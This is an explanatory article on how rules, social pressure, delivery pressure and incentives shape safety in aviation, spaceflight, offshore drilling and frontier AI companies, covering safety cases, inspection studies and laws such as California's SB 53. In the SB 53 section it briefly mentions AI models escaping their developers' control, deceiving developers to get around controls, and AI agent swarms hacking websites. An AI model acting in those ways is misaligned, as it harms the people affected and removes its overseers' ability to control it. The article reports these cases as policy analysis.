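# How rules, social pressure, delivery pressure and incentives affect safety in AI companies and other high-risk industries

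## The four factors and where the list comes from

Aviation, nuclear power, oil production, medicine and spaceflight all rely on technology that can kill people when it goes wrong. The chance of an accident depends on both the machinery and how people organise the work around it. Safety engineers use the term *sociotechnical system* for a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. These systems range in size from a car and its driver to the whole road network, with its vehicles, drivers and traffic law.

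Artificial intelligence fits the same description. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that policy work led by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has converged on treating AI as a sociotechnical system, even though experts still disagree about how to define AI. The reason, according to Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), is that a technology's safety in real use always depends on bureaucracy, labour, social convention and power as well as technical design.

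Four organisational and social factors affect safety in all these fields. *Rules* are requirements that come from law or an organisation's own policies. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its rules include its *safety framework*, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *Social pressure* comes from the public, staff, peers or powerful people, and has no legal force. *Delivery pressure*, which much of the literature calls productivity pressure, is pressure to finish work quickly or cheaply. An *incentive structure* is what an organisation rewards and punishes, whatever its stated aims. It includes *retaliation*, punishing someone for reporting a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay or shares. The usual target is a *whistleblower*, a current or former worker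 who reports danger or wrongdoing, either internally or to outsiders.

The four factors are vaguer causes of accidents than a cracked pipe, and for a long time investigators paid little attention to causes of this kind.

### Accidents with no broken part

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, such as a flammable liquid or a wet floor. In the traditional method, an investigator starts from the harm and traces the chain of events back to a "root cause", which is either a failed part or a person's mistake. The remedy is to replace the part or retrain the person.

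Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this method suited the fairly simple electromechanical machines of the past but not what engineers build now. Her field, system safety, goes back to the aerospace engineers who worked on American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s (MIT News, *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*). Much of her case depends on distinguishing reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specified requirements, while a system is safe if it has no accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can make its product with perfect reliability while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

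Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999 and never heard from again after it began its descent that December. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of contact, because thrust after touchdown could tip the craft over. But the legs were folded during the flight, and when they swung out for landing, the movement briefly triggered the sensors. The software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut the engines down, probably about 130 feet above the surface, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*. From that height, the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

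The craft sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction. Most of it comes from the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. The board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt about this one.

Whether anything broke depends on the definition of failure. Leveson says a part has failed only when it violates its own specified requirements, and she points out that the software engineers had been told such a signal would mean a landing. JPL's board writes that the software did not behave in the manner intended, and the project had wanted protection against a premature touchdown signal. A reader who judges by intentions could fairly call that a software failure. Either way, more reliable legs and sensors would not have saved the craft, because they did what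 their designers expected. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

According to the JPL report, a team of more than fifty senior specialists had drawn up a fault tree before the landing, a diagram that traces each possible disaster back to its possible causes. It included the premature touchdown signal, but the team stopped worrying about it because of how the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described the software's design and testing. Outdated methods therefore do not fully explain the mistake, since the team had found the danger using an old method and the mistake got through because of what the contractor told them.

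The board also said the project had been under considerable funding and schedule pressure from the start. JPL had to deliver the lander for roughly half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission that was itself cheap by past standards. To do this, JPL kept its own team small and relied on the contractor's managers, so JPL's line managers saw essentially none of the work. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 2000 that an outside panel had estimated the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%.

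Nobody can show that a better-funded project would have caught the touchdown flaw. But the board found several design weaknesses in the two missions that flew together, the lander and a pair of small probes, and judged that any of them could have caused a loss. Even with the touchdown signal fixed, the engineers would have flown a craft with other weaknesses, built under the same constraints.

Safety engineers use the term *systemic factor* for a condition of the whole organisation or its surroundings that changes the chance of many different accidents without directly causing any one of them. Dan Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, illustrates this with a crowded party where guests keep spilling their drinks. The organiser could ask the guests who spilled last time to be more careful, but a bigger room or a shorter guest list would work better, because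 the crowding makes every guest more likely to bump into someone. Engineers call the place where the glass tips over the "sharp end" and the crowding the "blunt end". Major accidents keep recurring with similar systemic causes, according to *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events* (2011). This is roughly what one would expect if investigators kept correcting the sharp end.

A weakness of the systemic view is that a single accident can never prove that a factor mattered if the factor only shifts the odds. Almost any disaster also looks systemic to someone who searches for background conditions afterwards. Comparisons across many organisations, or of one organisation before and after a change, are therefore much stronger evidence than a vivid case. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates how pressure and thin supervision could have contributed to a failure, but we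 can't use it to estimate how much they usually contribute.

### The list and its versions

The four factors are the first four entries in a fourteen-entry list that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2022. The list draws on Leveson and on two older lines of accident research: Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in some systems, and the work of Todd La Porte and others on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. The first factor is rules and regulations, possibly including internal policies as well as law. The second is social pressure from the general public and from well-connected, powerful people. The third is pressure to deliver quickly, and the fourth is incentives within the organisation, such as benefits for fast delivery and retaliation for whistleblowing.

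Some of the other ten factors are also about organisations, such as competition from rivals with different safety standards, the share of money and computing power that goes to safety, the size of the safety team, and safety culture. Others are closer to engineering, such as too few backups, too few layers of defence, no way to fail gracefully, cuts to inspection and maintenance, and the cost of safety mechanisms. Another is alarm fatigue, where repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond.

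*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) has its own version of the list, written for researchers who study whether AI could permanently damage humanity's prospects. It includes all four factors, but its incentive structure is that of a whole research field. The test is whether people are rewarded for improving safety when the work does not also make AI more capable. The list leaves out retaliation and adds the awareness and prudence of leaders, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call "leadership epistemics".

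In his later textbook, Hendrycks cuts the list of most important systemic factors to six: regulations, social pressure, competitive pressure, safety costs, safety culture and technosolutionism, the habit of trying to fix a problem just by adding technology. Only technosolutionism is really new, since both 2022 versions already included the cost of safety features. He moves backups and layered defences to a separate discussion of design. Delivery pressure and incentives no longer have their own entries, but parts of them appear under competitive pressure, which can push staff to cut corners, and under safety costs, which include delay.

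Delivery pressure is listed separately from competition because an organisation can be under pressure to deliver without having a rival. The pressure on the Mars Polar Lander came from a tight budget and a programme that aimed to send spacecraft to Mars every 26 months, and JPL's board mentions no rival trying to get there first. Incentives also deserve their own entry, because a company with no competitors can still promote the manager who ships on time and sideline the engineer who objects.

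These lists are based on a diagram. Hendrycks and Mazeika adapt their version from Leveson's safety control structure, a hierarchy that runs from the legislature through regulators and company management to the operator at the controls. Each level keeps the one below it within safe limits. For example, laws limit what companies may do, and company procedures limit what operators may do. Information also has to travel back up, through channels that Leveson says include audits, incident investigations and reporting systems. She builds on the work of Jens Rasmussen, whose model describes how organisations drift towards danger under everyday pressures.

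The hierarchy helps show how the four factors differ. Rules are the limits themselves. Delivery pressure and incentives often reach workers through the same managers who hand down the safety procedures, so an operator may get a checklist and an impossible deadline from the same manager on the same day. Social pressure can act on any level from outside. People who expect retaliation stop reporting bad news upward, so the levels above them make decisions based on inaccurate information.

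As a guide to action, though, the list is little more than a checklist of influences. None of the versions includes weights, so a reader can't learn from them whether a new law does more good than a longer deadline. The fourteen-entry list also gives no direction for its first four entries. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect rules and social pressure to encourage safer behaviour, often after something has already gone wrong, and they expect delivery pressure to make teams cut corners and ignore troubling signs. But Hendrycks notes elsewhere in the textbook that governments may impose strict regulation or may push an organisation to reach its goals fast, and that public attitudes can also work either way, so the direction has to be settled case by case.

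Competition, a neighbouring factor, is one source of delivery pressure. If a less careful rival moves faster, others feel they have to lower their own standards to keep up. Safety budgets, another neighbouring factor, include staff and computing power. They show an organisation's priorities, since a company can praise its safety team and still give it too few machines to run its tests.

The third, *safety culture*, covers the attitudes of an organisation's members towards safety and how these affect what they do. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's judgement that it is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". That may be right, but culture is hard to change by decree, and the four factors help form it. Staff learn what their employer thinks about safety by seeing what happens to a colleague who delays a launch. They also learn from how it responds to a *near miss*,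 an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some organisations treat a near miss as a warning, while others take it as evidence that their precautions were excessive. The second response can lead to the *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

### Where the factors enter the risk equation

A hazard is not yet a risk. A shark is a hazard, as Hendrycks remarks, but it poses no risk if nobody goes into the water. Hendrycks and Mazeika express the difference in an equation:

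Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard means how severe and widespread the source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The equation is "notional", in their word, and the multiplication signs only indicate that the terms interact, so it can't be used to calculate a number of deaths. It means that lowering any one term lowers the risk, and that the risk disappears if any term falls to zero.

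The textbook's example is a wet floor. The hazard is worse if the floor is more slippery, or if it is marble rather than carpet. Exposure rises with the number of people who cross the floor and how long it stays wet. Vulnerability depends on who falls, since a fall injures an old person with brittle bones more than a child.

If that floor is in a hotel lobby, rules can reduce all three parts of the risk. A building code that demands non-slip tiles reduces the hazard, a house rule that cleaners must rope off wet areas reduces exposure, and a requirement for handrails reduces vulnerability, because a guest who slips has something to grab. Social pressure can work for or against reducing the hazard, since complaints from guests might get the marble replaced, while an influential owner who likes marble might keep it. Delivery pressure raises exposure, because a cleaner with too many floors to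 finish will leave before this one dries, without roping it off. Incentives matter too. If the manager snaps at the cleaner who reports a leaking pipe, the next leak goes unreported and the floor stays wet for longer.

So each factor affects more than one term. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly expect what they call systemic safety research to lower hazard, exposure and vulnerability together.

They also divide the equation's result by the "ability to cope", meaning the capacity to recover afterwards. For a permanent catastrophe that capacity is zero, so they conclude that the risk is limitlessly great. This shows why irreversible accidents deserve special care, but it doesn't help in choosing between precautions, because every irreversible hazard gets the same infinite value however unlikely it is.

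A more useful extension is to add up the risk from all of a system's hazards. Suppose a plant has twenty hazards that each contribute one unit of risk. Engineers who eliminate one of them reduce the total by 5%. A management change that lowers exposure to all twenty by a tenth reduces it by 10%, though nobody could identify the particular accident it prevented. Conversely, if the engineers eliminate two hazards, the total falls from 20 to 18, but a new deadline that then raises exposure to the remaining eighteen by a tenth brings it back up to 19.8.

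## How safety rules work in dangerous industries

A safety rule lowers risk only if people follow it and somebody can tell when they don't. Regulators have tried several ways to achieve this. The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) sorts safety rules by whether they dictate a method or a result, and by whether they cover a single component, such as a valve, or the whole operation. Offshore oil and gas has rules of every combination, and its disasters led to long public inquiries, so there is a good record of how the rules performed.

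### Rules about components

A *prescriptive standard* specifies the method a company must use. The regulator names the type of valve or the interval between tests, and an inspector checks the company's work against a list. This works well when engineers understand the danger and it doesn't change. The company knows what to buy, and a court can easily decide who broke the rule.

Prescriptive rules work badly when technology changes faster than the rules. The National Academies committee notes that American regulators revise their rules slowly and that companies have no reason to exceed the listed minimum. Many of the requirements also come from industry bodies. The US offshore regulator, for example, has adopted more than 125 standards from organisations such as the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. A standard that needs every member's agreement tends to settle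 at what the least ambitious member will accept. Above all, a list of parts leaves out how the parts work together, so an inspector with a checklist would have passed the leg sensors on the Mars Polar Lander.

A *performance standard* specifies the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. For example, a blowout preventer is a stack of valves meant to close a well in an emergency. US rules require that its shears can seal the well during a blowout, but the manufacturer decides how to achieve this. The company shows by test or measurement that it meets the standard, and the regulator checks the figures.

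Nobody can directly measure how close a well is to blowing out, so regulators tend to measure something easier, which may not track the danger. Workplace injury rates, an obvious choice, would have misled them about offshore safety. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, Graham and Reilly (2011) compared the United States with Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia. American offshore workers had the highest reported death rate per hour worked but the lowest reported injury rate. Graham and Reilly suspected that American companies were failing to report injuries, which is hard to doubt.

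### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a large oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the government's narrowly prescriptive approach had held back offshore safety by "many years", The Independent reported. On land, British law had been moving since 1974 towards setting goals and letting employers work out how to meet them. The central one of Cullen's 106 recommendations, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, was that operators should have to produce a safety case for every installation.

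A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to run. The operator identifies the major accidents that could happen there and shows that it has adequate systems for managing safety and that it has cut, or will cut, the risk to workers to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. It then submits the safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, whose specialists check it for weaknesses. After a transitional period ended in November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. The operator therefore has to convince HSE that the installation is safe enough, whereas under a prescriptive rule an inspector has to find a breach.

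HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 the regulator had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Some operators responded by installing new equipment or better fire protection along escape routes. For 13 installations, HSE also compared the estimated risk before and after the operators' planned work. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70%.

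That figure is somewhat suspect because it comes from calculations in the companies' own safety cases, not from a count of deaths, and assumes that the companies would finish the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. HSE itself thought the regulations alone were unlikely to have produced the change, since companies had started repairs straight after the disaster. Aberdeen University researchers surveyed 21 companies, of which 9 said the regulations had directly shaped how they managed safety, and 10 of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. The effects of the regulations and the report are hard to separate, because the regulations put the report into law and companies could see them coming.

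Safety cases can fail when producing the document becomes the goal. Managers in the survey complained about paperwork, and one resented writing separate cases for installations of identical design. Companies often hired outside contractors to do the numerical risk analysis because they lacked the expertise. This is worrying because the people running the platform may then not understand the argument for its safety. When the researchers questioned 1,102 offshore workers, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, but 72% said that the need for an accepted case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks.

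A safety case also needs a regulator able to challenge it. In 2010 the United States adopted a related rule requiring offshore operators to run a safety and environmental management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. But the American regulator doesn't review these plans in advance. According to the National Academies committee, a deficient plan may be discovered only in an audit every three years or after a major failure.

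### Permission beforehand and payment afterwards

Acceptance of a safety case is a form of *licensing*, because the company may not start until the regulator agrees. Governments also license nuclear plants, airliners and new medicines. The applicant supplies the evidence and the regulator's staff review it. The main advantage is that a refusal comes before anyone can get hurt and while changes to the design are still fairly cheap.

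A licence, however, improves safety only if the regulator reviews the application carefully. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while its crew was completing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. BP had earlier asked to set an "unusually deep cement plug" in the well, and the regulator approved the request in 90 minutes, according to Reef Relief's *Commission report warns disaster 'might well recur' without significant reform* (2011). An understaffed regulator may delegate some of the checking to the applicant, as the American aviation authority did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

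Under *liability* rules, a company chooses its own precautions and pays for the damage if they fail. In principle this is the most flexible kind of rule, because the company can spend its safety budget wherever it does the most good. American law makes offshore operators pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill but caps their liability for other damage, at about $133 million after amendments in 2015. The cap can give operators a false sense of security. BP puts its total bill for the Macondo spill at $67 billion, including criminal and civil penalties.

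The National Academies committee worries that executives underestimate rare disasters, or assume that a liability cap, an insurer or bankruptcy will protect them. It also says that the threat of a lawsuit can lead managers back to following a checklist, because a company that has followed every detailed standard has a strong defence in court. Fear of lawsuits, it adds, discourages companies from sharing reports of near misses, which other operators could learn from. The offshore regulator's confidential scheme for such reports took more than a decade to attract companies that account for 90% of production. Airlines have legal protection when they share the same kind of information.

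### When a firm complies

All these rules except liability depend on enforcement, and the basic arithmetic is simple. A firm that cares only about money complies when

C < p × F + L

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, F is the penalty, and L is whatever else the firm expects to lose by not complying. L includes the firm's own accident costs and lost customers. It also includes bad publicity, which the section on public pressure takes up.

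Suppose a safety system costs $200,000 a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) Inspectors have a 5% chance each year of catching a firm without it, and the fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is $50,000 a year. Going without the system also adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the firm $20 million, which adds $100,000 a year in expected losses. Breaking the rule therefore has an expected cost of $150,000 a year, less than the $200,000 cost of obeying it, so the firm breaks the rule.

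To make compliance cheaper than breaking the rule, the regulator must raise the expected fine by another $50,000. It can inspect more often, to raise the chance of detection above the current 10%, or increase the fine above the current $2 million.

Now suppose the accident would do $200 million of damage, but the firm would lose only $20 million because that is all it owns. If it had to bear the whole loss, the accident term alone would be $1 million a year, and it would install the system even without an inspector. Because bankruptcy limits its loss, the firm leaves nine-tenths of the damage out of its calculation. This is the main reason not to rely on liability alone for accidents that could cost more than the company is worth.

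The condition is a simplification. Managers rarely know p, many firms obey rules they could profitably break, and others break rules they have never read. A high fine also deters only what the rules prohibit, so a firm that follows every rule can still take a dangerous step that the rules leave out.

### What inspections achieve

Inspectors usually go where the accidents are, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would make inspections look harmful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) is the best-known study that avoids this problem. California safety officials had randomly picked some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. The study compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had no inspection, following both groups through records from 1996 to 2006 and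 counting injuries by workers' compensation claims.

*OSHA Inspections* (Blanding, 2012) reports that injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to uninspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The average cost per injury must therefore have fallen by about 18%. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

The U.S. Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the causal evidence as moderate for two reasons. Officials chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list the officials chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. "Randomized" therefore slightly overstates the design, although the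 two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible. A sample of about 800 firms could also miss a small effect on jobs, so "no detectable job loss" doesn't mean that no jobs were lost.

The same team later studied a federal programme that did assign some inspections at random. It covered workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that published an account of the trial. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They also estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most.

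Li and Singleton (2019), two researchers outside that team, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. The federal programme gave priority to workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff, so workplaces just above it were similar to those just below but more likely to be inspected. Li and Singleton compared the two groups and found that inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work. In a working paper, Li and Singleton (2017) estimated the reduction at about 1.6 cases a year per 100 full-time workers. The benefit was clear in manufacturing but less evident in health services, according to the Maxwell School's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019).

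So inspections do prevent ordinary injuries. The fall in costs suggests that the precautions may also have saved employers money. If so, a firm that correctly weighed the cost of precautions against the expected penalties would have taken them already, so some of the benefit probably came from inspectors pointing out things that managers had overlooked.

It is much less clear what this implies for disasters. Researchers can count injuries at a few hundred factories and get an answer within a few years, but blowouts are too rare to study this way. The offshore figures also show that injury counts can be low while the death rate is high.

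### The offshore regulator before Deepwater Horizon

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated drilling in American federal waters. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. Graham and Reilly, who chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, told Congress that demand for revenue and pressure from industry had pushed the agency to put leasing and permits ahead of safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's report as describing a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

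People often call this *regulatory capture*, which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It certainly happened in its crude form. Inspector general reports had found staff taking gifts from companies they regulated and negotiating for jobs with them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010). But the most notorious scandal, in 2008, involved a group that handled royalty payments in a separate division from the safety inspectors, so it provides little evidence about how rigs were inspected.

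Most of the offshore inspectors who spoke to an Interior Department review board said that companies often pressed them to minimise the violations they reported, and the board found that their own managers gave them little support, according to HuffPost's *Regulatory Capture Of Oil Drilling Agency Exposed In Report*. The board counted 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The law required a visit to every facility at least once a year, so each inspector had to cover about one a week. Offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982, while the regulatory staff had shrunk by a third.

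Even an honest inspector with plenty of time would have struggled, because the companies knew much more than the agency did. The agency's new director admitted that it had no formal training or certification programme for inspectors, who learned from more experienced colleagues (Facing South, *Federal inspectors clueless about cementing, oil spill panel finds*, 2010). One federal employee told the commission's staff that the industry had ten times the agency's expertise in containing a deepwater blowout (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010). A regulator in that position has to rely on the industry to understand the danger, and can come to share the industry's view of it even if nobody is bribed.

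A shortage of knowledge also leads to *paper compliance*, where the records are in order but the danger remains. People without specialist training can check whether a form is complete or a test took place, but they can't easily judge whether the crew understood the result. Workers on site can often tell, which is one argument for the whistleblower laws described in a later section.

Before leaving the Macondo well, the crew ran a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing past the cement. The signs were there, but the crew decided that the test had succeeded. Graham and Reilly point out that no federal regulation specified how to carry out this test or what counted as passing. An inspector would therefore have had no rule to check the test against.

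How far the rules were to blame is still disputed. A government report in 2011 found "no evidence" that the agency's regulations were a cause of the blowout. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) attacks that conclusion. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. The regulations didn't make anyone misread the test, but a written pass mark would have made the misreading harder to defend. Graham and Reilly put most of the blame on management failures at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean.

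The capture story as a whole also faces a serious objection. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, points out that the government combined the agency's jobs in 1982 because dividing them had led to turf wars and lost royalties, and that the change had broad support. Elected politicians then spent years asking for more oil. Between 1982 and 1995, the agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation, but between 1996 and 2009 they testified at only one. On this view, the agency was doing roughly what Congress and the public wanted, which was also what the oil companies wanted.

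The two accounts imply different remedies. If the agency's conflicting duties caused the trouble, splitting it should help. The government did split it into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue, but Carrigan found that this changed little in how the staff worked together. Four years after the disaster, drillers and regulators still misunderstood the limits of blowout preventers, according to federal safety board findings reported by Bloomberg's Jim Polson. The Trump administration has since moved to reunify the regulators. Separation probably removes one source of pressure on a safety office, but it doesn't supply expertise or make politicians care about safety between disasters.

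### The case against heavy rules

Safety rules cost money and cause delays. The British industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on safety cases by the end of 1995, according to HSE. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government halted new deepwater drilling in May 2010. It lifted the ban in October, but new requirements delayed the first deepwater permit until the end of February 2011.

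Another complaint is that rules pile up. British managers liked the idea of rules that set goals but feared that the supporting regulations would bring back the old prescriptive ones. Once a requirement is in the regulations, companies have to keep meeting it even after better methods appear, unless they go through a cumbersome waiver process.

Strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors, whether or not the regulator intended this. A large operator can spread the cost of analysts and auditors over dozens of platforms, while a company with one platform has to cover it from that platform's income.

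Safety rules often cost less than critics expect. British spending on safety cases came in near the bottom of the official forecast. For the period to 2006, HSE's economists had predicted costs of about £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion and benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion, mostly from fewer everyday accidents, but by 1995 companies could quantify very little of those benefits. In the Gulf of Mexico, the National Academies committee found that the mixture of rules had not stopped operators from innovating. Levine (2012) told Congress that workplace inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, though that is a large extrapolation from a sample of 409 inspected workplaces in one state.

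The cost of a disaster can also justify expensive rules. At BP's figure of $67 billion, rules that cost the industry $2 billion would pay for themselves if they cut the chance of one such blowout by three percentage points. But nobody can measure whether a particular set of rules achieves that, so this argument can justify a lot of useless paperwork as well as useful precautions.

The hardest objection to answer is that safety rules burden small companies. Regulators could offer these companies simpler forms or shared experts, but exempting them entirely would be a mistake. A deepwater well is just as dangerous when a small company owns it, and liability restrains small companies less because they have less to lose in court.

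## The rules that bind AI developers

American state laws require frontier AI developers to publish a document on how they handle the worst dangers and to follow it. No American statute requires them to get permission before training or releasing a model, whereas an oil company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can run a platform in British waters. Congress has not passed an AI safety law, and in early December 2026 politicians were still arguing about whether a federal law should replace the states' laws.

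### What developers must do now

California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law covers any company that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

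A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

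These rules concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

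Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition leaves out most near misses. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into a retailer's computers and did $200 million of damage but hurt nobody, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls.

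The example is fairly realistic. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two senators wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 about swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites. The gap in California's definition was deliberate, since changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. California will therefore learn less from near misses than it could.

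SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but officials mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. In September 2026 California passed two laws that may eventually help. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

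Neither law makes inspection compulsory. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire an approved auditor to build or run an AI system. A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. A company might still want an audit because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case. So California is relying on liability to create demand for auditors, and liability is a weak incentive to prevent damage that a company could never pay for.

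Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also order a company to restrict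 or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 gives to no official.

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for developers; the laws set standards for auditors | Approved auditors, if a developer hires one | Approval criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
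| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual audit | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; test the largest ones and reduce their risks | European Commission | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

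### What the fines could deter

These laws impose fairly similar duties but very different fines. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), SB 53 penalizes large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

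If a developer had a turnover of $47 billion a year, the EU could fine it up to 3% of that, or $1.41 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The developer would take in enough revenue to cover California's maximum in about 11 minutes and the EU's in about 11 days.

The deterrence condition in the previous section compares the expected fine with the cost of obeying. Suppose the developer's framework requires another round of tests, and the delay would cost $20 million. If the developer skipped the tests, California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation, even if it were certain to be caught. If skipping them broke EU law, a 1.4% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make the tests worthwhile.

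This comparison shows that SB 53's fines alone are too small to justify the expense of costly precautions. California's original ceiling was $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis, but this company would earn that in under two hours. The comparison doesn't show that the EU's law deters more, let alone 1,410 times as strongly. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and a high ceiling deters little if the regulator never imposes a large fine. California can also fine a company for several violations at once, and a public finding that a company misled people about safety could drive away customers and staff. For many companies, an order to withdraw a model from Europe would probably be worse than either fine.

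Another weakness of SB 53's penalty is that California fines a company for breaking promises it wrote itself, so a developer that makes ambitious promises has more ways to break the law than one whose framework is vague. Raising the maximum fine would make this worse. The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, but it doesn't say how safe a model has to be.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

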